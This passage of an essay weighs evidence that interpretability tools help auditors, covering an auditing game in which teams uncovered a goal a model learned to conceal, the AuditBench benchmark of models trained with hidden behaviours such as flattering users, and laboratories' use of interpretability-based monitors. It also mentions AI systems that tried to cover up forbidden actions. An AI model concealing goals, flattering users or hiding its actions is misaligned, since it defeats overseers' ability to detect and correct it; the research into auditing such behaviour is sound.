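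This is an impressive result for an interpretability tool, but the table gives little reason to credit the tool with it. The other team with sparse autoencoders took three times as many researcher-hours as the team without them. Team 3 made the model begin its answers with words like "I should remember not to mention", read hundreds of the continuations, and then planned to search the training data for phrases that kept coming up. They got there slightly sooner because an invented name happened to appear in two places. The clearest difference is between the teams that had the training data and the one that did not.

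Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the training data by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in Team 1's solution, though sparse autoencoders beat that kind of search in other uses. They also warn that four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few for confident comparisons between techniques, and that a handful of documents may not describe what is hidden in a real model.

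The game gives the defence some evidence that auditing can work, but it doesn't settle whether explanations help. Skilled people found a goal that the model had learned to conceal, but one team did so without interpretability tools.

### Tools that work until somebody uses them

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of this model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could practise on it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. This is close to the collection of faulty models that people wanted in 2021 for debugging.

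The auditor reading the technical explanations was an AI agent rather than a person. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had a second AI write a variety of opening texts and collected the model's continuations, without looking inside the model. The next two best tools worked similarly. The tools that did look inside gave mixed results. They helped with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had undergone the milder training against confessing, where average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any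 type of model. One technique, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent.

The most relevant finding for the charge is what Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They developed the tools using a quick proxy measure of whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on that measure but did not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it could not separate useful output from noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis.

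People in the quality-testing study similarly hesitated to reject the model even when they saw importance assigned to the wrong part of the picture. An explanation can contain the answer without helping the reader reach it. The same complaint was made about loan applicants, but here it applies to an auditor with far more technical knowledge.

The benchmark can't measure false alarms, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. The auditor also got ten guesses per run, so it could easily be right by luck. A human expert might get more out of a sparse autoencoder, as Team 1 did, than the fairly small model that served as the auditor.

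### Interpretability in daily use

The laboratories that build these tools have been changing their priorities. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and would instead try to solve practical safety problems directly, measuring its progress by experiment.

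Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim to fully understand how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to affect safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what a model is doing. Another is that AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

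Lindsey reports that methods that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its working systems, but that the methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This supports the defence better than most of the experiments do, because engineers at a leading laboratory rely on interpretability for part of their safety work and can compare it with the alternatives every day. But this is still a company's account of its own tools. The admission about reliability is more credible than the rest, since a team has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own work.

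### Whether engineers need tests too

A researcher who builds a tool for people like herself can try it out on her own work. This gives her an advantage over someone who builds for loan applicants, because an engineer can often check an explanation by experiment. If a heatmap is red over a source tag, for example, she can erase the tag, run the model again, and know within a minute whether the heatmap was right. Engineers can therefore tolerate explanations that are sometimes wrong, as long as the explanations suggest things worth checking.

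But she can only check what the explanation shows her. If a model relies on a faint blur that never shows up in the heatmap, she has nothing to erase, and she will conclude that the model is fine. The tool will seem better to her than it is, because she will remember the source tags she caught and may never hear about the blurs she missed. This matters even more to an auditor, whose main job is to keep serious faults from getting through.

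Builders who are also the intended users therefore still need to test their tools on people, preferably not just themselves. The data scientists studied by Kaur and others had the right training but still misread the charts. A good test would hide faults in some models and not in others, and compare engineers who have the tool with engineers who have only their usual methods. Adebayo and colleagues included a sound model but no group without heatmaps, Marks and colleagues included a team without sparse autoencoders but no sound model, and the husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues included neither.

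Researchers don't need to run such a test on every method. They can first rule out methods whose heatmaps barely change when someone resets the model, and give engineers only the rest.
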